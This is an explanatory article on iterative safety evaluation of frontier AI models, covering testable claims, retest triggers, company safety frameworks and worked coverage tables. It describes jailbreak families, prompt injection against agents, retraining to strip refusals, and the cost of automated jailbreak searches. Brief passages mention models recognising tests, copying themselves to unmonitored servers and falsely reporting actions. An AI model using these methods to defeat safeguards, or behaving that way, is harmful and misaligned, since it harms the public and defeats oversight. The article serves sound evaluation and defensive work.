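# Iterative Safety Evaluation of Frontier AI Models: Attack Families, Stopping Rules and Thresholds

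## What an iterative safety evaluation is

In an iterative safety evaluation, evaluators test an artificial intelligence (AI) model for ways it could cause serious harm, the developer fixes what they find, and the evaluators test the altered model again. Testing can begin while the model is still in training and continues after the public has access. One pass through testing, scoring and decision is called a round. Some evaluators work for the company that built the model, others for government institutes or independent organisations. All of them must decide before they start which attacks to try, when they may stop trying, and which results require action.

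Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The same general-purpose model can write essays, program computers and answer questions about chemistry. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2023, but it is now far behind the frontier. Safety evaluations of frontier models deal mostly with severe harms, especially help with biological or chemical weapons and automated attacks on computer networks. Many developers also test whether a model could automate AI research, since that could bring on every other risk sooner.

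### Why one test is not enough

A single thorough test before release is rarely enough, because models rarely stay as they were on the day of the test. Developers train a model in stages, and a test of an early version may reveal little before fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular uses, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Even a finished model can gain ability without retraining when people build better tools around it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model new tools and prompts, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and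 all of them when it had several attempts. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or more computing time.

Safeguards change as well. A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using a dangerous capability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or limiting who gets access. After a developer repairs a filter, users get a system that nobody has tested yet, and the repair may stop one phrasing of an attack while a close variant still works.

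Attackers learn from each other and from their own failures. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse is useful only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. A team that met this standard in the spring may not meet it in the autumn, after far more people have had months to experiment.

Some risks also arise before release. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run a copy without the developer's filters. Barnett and Thiergart add that a powerful model with harmful aims of its own could subvert the company's internal security and copy itself to an unmonitored server. An evaluation in the last week before launch would come too late to prevent either.

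### Testing ability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers help it perform at its best. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design in which novices work through a simulation of the steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model adds. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often begin with cheaper tests. They may check whether the new model scores below an older one that they already consider safe, or whether it can supply one particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and need in order to succeed.

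Safeguards interfere with this kind of test, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. When Anthropic examined its models' knowledge of biology in 2023, it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts and taught them how to jailbreak the model (get around its safeguards). The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* reports that the experts also used an interface without the usual monitoring.

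A safeguard evaluation uses many of the same techniques, but the safeguards stay on and the testers try to defeat them. If a chatbot refuses a question about producing a toxin, for example, the tester might ask again as a scene from a novel, then in a rarely spoken language, then as ten harmless-looking questions. Testing in which people or programs act as attackers is called red teaming. Evaluators sort the attempts into attack families, which are groups of attacks that exploit the same weakness and need similar access and effort. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a safeguard on most requests in a harmful domain, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new attack for each question.

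Neither test shows what a model does when left to act without a malicious user. To test that, evaluators might give the model a routine job on a simulated company network, leave a password it has no permission to use within its reach, and watch what it does. Researchers call such a test a honeypot when the model appears able to do harm undetected. Bad conduct in a honeypot demonstrates a problem, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that good conduct is much weaker evidence, because a capable model might recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, found that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before.

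A developer may need all of these tests for one model. If the model cannot help with a weapon at all, it hardly matters how strong its filter on that subject is. If it can help, a strong filter still doesn't show how the model will handle the password.

### One round, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a chatbot that has a dangerous level of biology knowledge, according to its capability evaluations. The first step is to state a claim that specifies the attacker, the system and the harm, and that a test could prove false: a person with basic training in biology, using the public version for a month, cannot get it to guide them through making a known pathogen.

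Next the evaluators choose five families of attacks that such a person could plausibly carry out, and run 80 attempts in each, 400 in all. Then they score the answers by a rule written beforehand, which must cover cases such as correct but incomplete instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that count as successful under this rule. If 12 attempts succeed, the rate is 12 out of 400, or 3%.

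The evaluators then compare the result with the limit the company set in advance. If the limit is 5% overall, the chatbot passes. But suppose all 12 successes came from a single family. The rate within that family is 12 out of 80, or 15%, and an attacker who knew this would ignore the other four. Whether the chatbot passes therefore depends on whether the limit applies overall or to each family. In a capability evaluation, the evaluators compare the result with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. Some developers also set a lower alert threshold, which triggers fuller testing before the model reaches the capability threshold.

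Someone then has to decide whether to release, restrict, repair or halt, and that decision should not be left to the person most eager to launch. Google DeepMind, for example, requires a governance body to approve a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before the company releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the frontier AI safety research non-profit METR, includes the passage on this requirement.

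In the invented case, the company chooses repair, and its engineers retrain the filter on the 12 successful attacks. Testing again with those 12 would show only that the filter now catches the attacks it was trained on. The evaluators therefore need held-out attacks, which they keep from the engineers and use only to check the repair. If these also produce no harmful output, the evaluators have a clean result, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds no risk has not shown that the risk is low, particularly when it had little access or few resources.

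### Stopping a test and halting a model

In this field, "stopping" can mean ending a test because the evaluators know enough, or halting a model's training or release because the test, or something else, has revealed too much risk.

A test can end whether or not the company halts the release. In the invented case, the evaluators might find a universal jailbreak on the first afternoon and end the test because the claim is already false, and the company would then halt the release. Or they might test for a month, find nothing, and stop after the planned number of attempts, and the release would go ahead. A stopping rule is the condition, fixed in advance, that ends the sampling or the search for attacks. Halted work also needs a resumption criterion, the condition that must hold before it may start again.

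A halt does not have to follow from a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

### From expert red teaming to published frameworks

The practice of testing in rounds took shape around GPT-4. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually 41, from fields including nuclear risk and education. They tested early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards, with a new round for each added layer of protection. Microsoft was building Bing Chat on the same model, and more than 20 specialists first explored the raw model before more than 50 attacked the product in weekly sprints. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the second group started from a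 list of known risks and found new ones. OpenAI published its findings in the GPT-4 system card, which accompanied the model's release in 2023. Both companies learned what to fix from these exercises, but the Forum's account includes no predetermined result that would have blocked a release.

Companies began to publish such conditions in September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, following an idea that METR had proposed the same year. The approach centres on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, for which a developer would promise tighter security, controls on release and real-time monitoring. In May 2024, at a summit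 in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies adopted the approach in a voluntary pledge, and four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life and to publish thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without further protection. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

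Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, when METR made its latest comparison: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six other signatories as having none, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. The comparison identifies nine recurring elements.

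| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

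The elements that all twelve policies share are the ones that bind a company least. It is hard to tell when a company has broken a promise of safeguards and oversight, whereas a threshold that triggers a halt can be checked, at least in principle. A quarter of the companies have no threshold. Five make no commitment to eliciting a model's full capabilities, so a low score from one of them could reflect a weak model or a weak test. Only six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

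There is evidence that the commitments affect developers' conduct. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several developers reported that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. Comparing companies is harder because they word their thresholds differently and often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. This matters more now that laws in the European Union and California require such frameworks.

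METR's count is most out of date on halting. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own. All four are among the six companies whose policies had every element in METR's count. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and added a clarification in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but the clarification does not commit it to pausing.

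Such revisions are frequent. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, the latest numbered 3.4. A finding that a model stayed below a threshold therefore means little unless the evaluator also records which versions of the policy and the model the test used.

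## Stating the claim, the system under test and the dates of testing

"The model is safe" is too vague a claim to test. Before the first attack, evaluators should write down a narrower claim, the exact system it covers, and the dates or events that will trigger another test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a ten-member international network of government evaluators, to which the institute belongs, reached a consensus that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.

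### A claim that a test could prove false

A testable claim names a system in a stated configuration, an attacker, a harmful result, and the highest rate at which that result may occur. Evaluators describe the attacker by skill, money, time and access to the model. These details come from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and by what steps.

The attacker's skill affects how testers should behave. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, recommends that testers use prompts a novice would write if the threat model concerns a novice. Testers could take such prompts from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. But a novice can copy an expert's jailbreak from an internet forum, so testers should state in the claim whether the attacker may use published attacks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security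 Chapter* is part of a Code of Practice that developers can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act. It requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in their threat model.

For biology, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* distinguishes a model that helps a novice create a known threat from one that helps an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A claim about the novice might read as follows, with invented numbers:

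> The public chatbot will give correct and usable answers to no more than 1 in 100 requests from a fixed list about making known pathogens. This limit applies to a user who has basic training in biology, $2,000, one month and three ordinary paid accounts, and who may use any published jailbreak.

The budget is too small to hire a specialist. The number of accounts matters because the company may close any account it catches. The claim covers only "known" pathogens, and new ones are left to a separate test with expert testers. "Usable" needs a baseline, because an attacker gains nothing new from a chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia. OpenAI's baseline is what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

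The claim should specify the rate's unit, such as per request or per person. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one usable answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A company that wants to know whether an attacker ever succeeds should state the rate per person over the whole month. That rate is closer to the real danger but much harder to test, because each data point takes a volunteer and a month, while a program can send thousands of single requests overnight.

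The list of requests also has to cover the whole domain. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Safeguards may work differently across languages, so if evaluators tested only in English, their claim should be limited to English.

For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the attacker may never talk to the model directly. Suppose an online shop has an assistant that reads customers' e-mails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $100. An outsider could hide instructions in an e-mail in the hope that the assistant will follow them, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The claim might be:

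> If an outsider with ordinary programming skills, who can reach the assistant only by e-mail, spends one week attacking it, no more than 1 in 1,000 of the hostile e-mails will make it reveal another customer's data or exceed the refund limit.

Evaluators would build a simulated shop and check its refund records and outgoing mail, because the assistant's report may be wrong. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, lists falsely claiming to have taken an action as one way agents fail. The shop also needs a claim that covers use without an attacker, because an agent can process the wrong refund during routine use, and a tool can stop working or return garbled data.

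Some evaluators don't start from a threat model. The international network left open whether evaluations should use one, since some tests only measure performance on a public benchmark. Such tests can reveal abilities that nobody had thought to worry about. But a company can't decide on a release from a benchmark score alone, because the score isn't tied to a particular attacker or harm. UK AISI argued in its earlier article that evaluators need detailed and rigorous threat models to assess risk from their results. The details often come from sensitive information about attackers and their methods, so outsiders may see only a vaguer version of the claim.

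### Describing the system

A model's name doesn't identify what the evaluators tested, because one name can cover many configurations. The record should include:

- the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights from one moment in training
- whether the developer had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, or supplied a "helpful-only" version without that training
- the filters and account monitoring in operation
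- the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message
- the tools, documents, stored memory and network access available to the model
- how much computing the model could spend on each answer

A result may fail to transfer when any of these changes. GPT-4 Turbo's far better results on software flaws came from new tools and prompts, with no change to its weights. A filter in a company's chat window doesn't stop a customer who reaches the same model through an interface without one. If a checkpoint with refusal training is unhelpful on biology, testers have learned little about what a thief could do with the weights, since the thief could train the refusals away. Failures can also take a new form inside a product. Singapore AISI points out that a model that invents historical facts might invent a refund policy once it becomes a customer-service chatbot,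 and a test on history questions wouldn't measure how often.

If a helpful-only version with every planned tool cannot perform a dangerous task, the public version of the same checkpoint, with refusals and filters added, probably can't either. But a failure by the public version doesn't show that the helpful-only version would also fail. Evaluators with time for only one capability test should therefore test the least restricted version. Under the European Commission's Code, developers are to give evaluation teams access to that version where appropriate.

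A safeguard evaluation needs the opposite choice, because it tests whether the finished product withstands attacks. Singapore AISI advises testers to reach the system in the same way as its users, with the same filters, tools and memory, and to isolate the test so that it cannot affect live services. Doing both is hard, because an isolated agent has to work with imitations of outside services and may act differently with the real ones. Testers should record which tools were real.

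### What calls for another test

The Code distinguishes light tests from full assessments. A light test, such as an automated set of questions, need not meet the Code's usual standards of rigour, and developers run it at trigger points they choose and justify. In a full assessment, the developer identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, makes fixes and repeats the process. Developers must complete a full assessment before release, and another when something has materially undermined their reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

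METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) specifies trigger points for an imaginary developer. METR wrote it to illustrate how to meet the EU and Californian rules, and does not believe following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

| Event | European Commission's Code | METR's example | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months pass | Updated report on the most capable models, with three exceptions | Full assessment, with the same exceptions | Decision on whether to update the report |
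| Training compute grows | Developer chooses the trigger | Light test at each doubling | No amount stated |
| Model gets new tools | New assessment if they change the model materially | Light test beforehand | Not listed separately |
| Use widens | New assessment if use changes materially | Light test before new teams get access or major internal work begins | New assessment if risk rises materially |
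| Something goes wrong in use | Serious incidents and near misses count | New assessment if earlier assumptions change | Serious incidents count |

METR counts effective compute, which usually means training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. With a test at every doubling, the intervals between tests grow as training proceeds, and the last test before the end of a run could come when half of the compute is still to be used. METR left a blank for the developer to justify its trigger points, and a good justification for testing at every doubling would include evidence of how much ability a model can gain in a single doubling.

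OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's. Under the Code, a developer may skip the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting, such as its tools, have not changed. OpenAI's exemption requires only that the capabilities have not "materially" changed. OpenAI also says only that it "may from time to time" run light tests, so an outsider would find it hard to show that it had missed one.

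The other two exceptions apply when a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month and when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed.

An unchanged model can still become more dangerous as attackers learn. UK AISI's earlier article names new agent software and newly discovered ways around safeguards as reasons to test again, along with changes by the developer such as a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Under the Code, if outside developments materially undermine the earlier evaluations, the developer only has to update its report "within a reasonable amount of time". But if a developer's own change calls for a new assessment, the developer must finish it before the change reaches the market.

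Developers can learn of such developments from user feedback, incident reports, public forums, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. The Code also requires them to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and to update the report if one of those conditions occurs. For the biology claim, one condition might be the publication of a jailbreak that works on most of the listed requests. Because the condition is already written down, the company doesn't have to debate whether the news is serious enough to require an update.

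### Models "similarly safe or safer"

A developer that releases several related models would waste effort by testing each in full. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

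The comparison must hold separately for each risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous ability in question. The developer must also know of no other difference, in safeguards or anything else, that could materially raise the risk. A model that meets these conditions doesn't need a six-monthly report or independent external testing.

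The exemption is sensible for a small model trained alongside a large one, but it has two weak points. First, a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Second, if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing work, and the exempted model can stay on the market during that time even though the comparison that justified its exemption no longer holds.

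### Testing during training and before internal use

Since theft and sabotage are possible before release, some testing has to come earlier. METR's imaginary developer begins its assessment at the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and runs a light test before it uses the model for significant internal operations. OpenAI's narrower framework covers released models, and covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

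Early testing takes time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and methods. Pausing training for that long at every trigger point would leave expensive chips idle, but if the developer kept training, the results would apply to an outdated checkpoint. Each additional person with deep access to unreleased weights could also make theft more likely.

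A light test is the realistic choice for most trigger points during training. UK AISI's earlier article describes a pilot scheme with three tiers. The first is automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results suggest a relevant increase in ability, evaluators spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation, new attacks and some expert red teaming. A large jump in ability or a worrying result at that stage leads to several weeks of full red teaming, sometimes including trials with human volunteers.

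### Starting from the decision

The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing, access or expertise. INESIA brings together four French organisations, including the measurement specialists at LNE (2025). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice, which is to establish which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. INESIA also advises starting with light tests, going deeper only if those give a signal, and stating the limitations clearly in the report.

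This can exclude tests that look valuable. If a company has already decided to treat a model as over a capability threshold and apply the stronger safeguards, a month-long trial with novices is unlikely to change what it does next, but a month spent attacking the safeguards might. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

The advice to begin with light tests is riskier, because it works only if a light test rarely misses a dangerous model. Suppose it detects 80% of the models that a full evaluation would flag. One in five of those models would then pass without closer examination, and the test records wouldn't reveal the misses because no full evaluation was run. UK AISI calls it an open scientific question how far results from one tier can stand in for those of a higher one. Evaluators can reduce the risk by setting a low threshold for further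 testing and accepting many false alarms, and by occasionally running the full evaluation on a model that passed to see what the light test missed.

### Fixed plans and surprises

If evaluators can redefine the attacker, the scoring or the end date after seeing the results, they can make almost any model pass. Fixing the plan in advance prevents this, but it also limits what evaluators can find, because they write the plan before they know how the model behaves. The Code therefore also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. UK AISI has used both methods in expert red teaming. Testers either work through the defined steps of a scenario or start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets.

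Evaluators can separate the fixed part of the test plan from the open part. They use the fixed part to judge whether the claim stands. They give the open part its own time and use it to develop claims for the next round. A harmful success in the open part still counts against release, because a real attacker could use the same method. A few hours of exploration without a harmful success is very weak evidence in the model's favour.

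Even the fixed part may need changes, for example if the scoring rule turns out to miss a kind of harmful answer. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's guidance on automated tests, allows such revisions but asks evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. UK AISI adds a precaution from ordinary machine learning, which is to adjust prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measure the model on another.

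In the online shop, a tester might notice that the assistant ignores a hostile e-mail on Monday, saves part of it to memory, and obeys it on Tuesday. Under the original claim, the evaluators counted each e-mail separately and scored the assistant's immediate response, so they recorded Monday's e-mail as a failed attack. They should leave the original count unchanged, report the discovery beside it, and write a new claim that covers a whole week of messages.

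## Choosing which families of attack to run

Once the claim specifies an attacker, evaluators can work out which attacks that person could carry out. There are far too many to try one by one. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play settings and text encodings, and counted more than 100 million ways to combine them. Evaluators therefore choose families of attack and test a sample from each. Leaving out a family can do more damage than sampling it thinly, because the attack success rate doesn't show that the family is missing.

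### Eight families

The simplest attacker, a user with no special skill, an ordinary account and a few minutes to spare, asks for what they want and rephrases the request if the model refuses. These plain and reworded requests test refusal training, and every claim about misuse requires them because they give the baseline for every other attack. They also catch surprising gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes systems that answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in a category where the developer had installed safeguards.

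Multi-turn persuasion represents a patient attacker with no technical skill, who starts with an innocent topic and moves slowly towards the harmful one, or argues with each refusal. The attack takes an ordinary account and perhaps an hour. It tests whether the model keeps refusing in a long conversation, and whether the filters read all of it or only the latest message. A claim about any system where users can reply to the model requires testing with this family. Single-turn results are a poor substitute. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, found that success rates for single-turn and multi-turn attacks differed by more than 15 percentage points for 8 of the 15 models.

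An attacker can also disguise a request by translating it, encoding it or putting it in an image. This takes only ordinary access and a little technical curiosity. These attacks usually exploit a difference in ability between the model and its filter. A capable model may understand a language or code that a smaller monitoring model does not, which is why the UK institute warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack. Any claim about a system with a separate filter, or with users in several languages, should cover disguised requests.

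In an automated search, a program sends many variants of a prompt and may use the answers to choose the next ones. The attacker needs programming skill, some money and access to the model's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the UK institute's testers sent a system thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions it had first refused to provide. Such a search tests account monitoring and request limits as well as refusals, because thousands of failures should attract attention. The claim requires an automated search if the attacker has the time and money for thousands of requests.

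A universal jailbreak takes more skill to find, so it represents an attack by an expert, or by a novice who has copied an expert's method. One may take hours or days to find but only minutes to use. It tests the complete system because it has to get past both refusals and filters. This family is needed for claims about pathogens, since an attacker would need many answers, and for any claim that allows the attacker to use published attacks.

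An attacker who knows the subject can split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers. Each question deserves a reply on its own, so only safeguards that connect several messages or conversations can detect the pattern. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship model, now handle context across conversations better. Evaluators need this family of attack when the harm is a long project whose parts have ordinary uses. They can leave it out when a single answer would do the damage, or when the attacker in the claim knows too little to divide up the work.

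Hidden instructions, or prompt injection, simulate an attack by an outsider who may have no account but can put text in front of an agent. This family tests whether the agent treats outside text as information or as orders, and whether its permissions limit the damage when it follows instructions it shouldn't. It is required for the claim about the online shop's assistant and for any other claim about an agent that reads material outsiders can write.

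Finally, someone who has the model's weights can retrain it. This takes programming skill and rented computing time, and the UK institute found that basic techniques remove refusals cheaply. An evaluation should include retraining whenever it supports a claim about an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), stolen weights, or a model that customers can fine-tune through a company's API.

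### How much effort to require

A family counts as tested only if the evaluators tried hard enough. Experts at the UK institute measured how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second, which took more than seven hours. An evaluator who allowed five hours would have broken the first system and might well have reported finding no universal jailbreak in the second.

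The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so these times measure how long a safeguard delays an expert. They do not show how long a novice would need, which the institute expects to be far longer, or whether a novice could use the answers. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and in the same period basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on other new systems.

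The effort also depends on the harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, put the effort at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and called open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Evaluators should therefore set a separate minimum for each harm, because a good result for biology could otherwise conceal a weak one elsewhere. When Timm and colleagues tested two versions of xAI's Grok, an expert's attacks revealed 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the numbers for chemistry, explosives, cyberattacks, and radiological and nuclear weapons stayed about the same or rose.

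In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. In May, The Star also reported that the newest ChatGPT had been broken in six hours, apparently in the same test.

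Hours of human work are becoming a less complete measure of the effort behind an attack as attackers automate. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert might start an automated attack in a few minutes and leave it to send requests all night, so evaluators should record the number of requests and the cost as well as the hours.

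Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated that a random search with their own tools would cost about $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The novice in the invented biology claim has $2,000, enough to pay for the Grok search more than 30 times if someone published comparable tools.

### From the threat model to a coverage table

Evaluators can draw up a table with a row for each attack family and a column for each safeguard. They cross out the families that the attacker described in the claim cannot use or has no reason to use. In each cell, they write either the minimum effort they will spend on testing that combination, in attempts, hours or money, or the reason they will not test it. The minimum only prevents the search from ending too early, and evaluators decide separately when it may end.

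Testers have to switch safeguards on and off to fill in the columns separately. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that red teams testing a model's defences should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. If an attack fails against the complete system but succeeds once the filter is off, only the filter is stopping it, and a small change to the filter could expose the model.

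The first worked table uses the biology claim about a novice with $2,000, one month and three accounts. Suppose the company offers the model through an API, without tools or fine-tuning. It has trained the model to refuse, it filters every message and answer, and it closes accounts that repeatedly set off filter alerts. The claim lists 100 requests, and all the numbers are invented.

| Family | Refusal training (filters off) | Filters | Account monitoring |
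|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and reworded requests | 100 requests, 5 wordings each | Same prompts | Whole list from one account |
| Persuasion over many turns | 50 conversations | 50 conversations | Empty: depends only on alerts, which the filter tests count |
| Disguised or translated requests | 100 requests, 10 disguises each | Same prompts | Empty: same reason |
| Automated search | 20 requests, 2,000 tries each | Same search | Search from three accounts until the company closes them or the money runs out |
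| Universal jailbreaks | Empty: must beat refusals and filters together | All published ones, plus 40 expert hours | Each successful one, used for the whole list from a new account |
| Splitting the task | Empty: each part deserves an answer | Empty: same reason | 10 projects, planned by novices, over one month |
| Hidden instructions | Empty: the model reads nothing that outsiders write | Empty: same reason | Empty: same reason |
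| Retraining | Empty: no access to weights or fine-tuning | Empty: same reason | Empty: same reason |

The claim is about a novice, but the evaluation includes 40 expert hours because the novice may use any published jailbreak, and an expert could publish a new one during the month. Forty hours is nearly six times what the UK institute needed for the harder of its two systems. The figure is still a judgement, and a company with a better-defended model would need a higher one.

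The row for splitting shows, before any test is run, that no safeguard in the table can stop this attack. The company's monitoring responds only to filter alerts, and harmless-looking questions don't trigger any. The company must either add a safeguard that looks across conversations or show that novices can't plan the split, which is why the test in that cell has novices do the planning.

A cell can stay empty only while the reason for leaving it empty still holds. If the company starts to sell fine-tuning, it has to fill in the retraining row, and if it gives the model a web browser, it has to fill in the row for hidden instructions.

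For an open-weight model the claim has to change, because account limits don't restrict someone with a private copy. The new attacker has ordinary programming skills, $2,000 for computing time and one month. Suppose the developer has trained the model to refuse and removed dangerous biology from the training data. Other companies will build agents on the model, so a second claim covers outsiders who try to hijack those agents.

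| Family | Refusal training | Removal of dangerous training data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and reworded requests | 100 requests, once each, as a baseline | Same requests after testers have removed the refusals |
| Persuasion, disguise, splitting, automated search and universal jailbreaks | Empty: retraining removes refusals more cheaply | Empty: retraining is the stronger test |
| Hidden instructions | 200 attacks on a sample agent, half of them developed on a private copy | Empty: the outsider wants the agent to act, not to share knowledge |
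| Retraining | $100 spent on removing refusals | $2,000 spent on teaching the missing material back |

This table has no column for filters or monitoring, since anyone with a copy of the model can run it without them. Five families that fill most of the first table share a single row here, because testing them would take weeks and reveal little about an attacker who needs only an afternoon to retrain the model not to refuse.

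Most of the effort goes into the last cell. The UK institute reports early evidence that removing certain training data can prevent a model from learning harmful skills without losing useful ones, but it is unclear how well this works in practice. The developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a weakness found a year later will stay in them.

Hidden instructions remain in the table because the outsider can't retrain the copy of the model that a shop is running. But the outsider can download the same weights and practise in private, with no risk of having an account closed. Half of the 200 attacks imitate this private practice.

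### Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

Evaluators also have to decide whether to prepare the attacks in advance. A fixed set of prompts, used on every model, is easy to run and repeat, and it shows whether old weaknesses have returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then running new rounds of automated attacks. An adaptive attacker reads each answer and changes the next attempt in response. The most dangerous attackers also know how the defence works. Few real attackers would stop after one failed prompt, so a claim about misuse usually needs adaptive tests as well.

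Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, compared the two approaches on seven models. They built a system in which one model writes tests, a second is the target and a third judges the results. The system tries each category of risk once and then favours the categories where it has found failures. To choose a category, it draws a random number for each from this distribution and picks the highest:

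> θ ~ Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1)

A category's draws average 4/7 (57%) after five tests with three failures, and 1/7 (14%) after five tests with none. Draws for an untested category average 50%, so it still gets tested. The comparison test sent the stored prompts to the target unchanged, and both conditions used the same scoring rules.

The most detailed experiment tested Kimi K2.6, using seven models as both test writers and judges, in all 49 combinations. The stored prompts produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. Adaptive tests produced rates between 8.1% and 77%, and the rate was higher than with the stored prompts for every combination of judge and test writer. In separate experiments on agents, the stored prompts caused almost no failures, while adaptive tests revealed many in every model.

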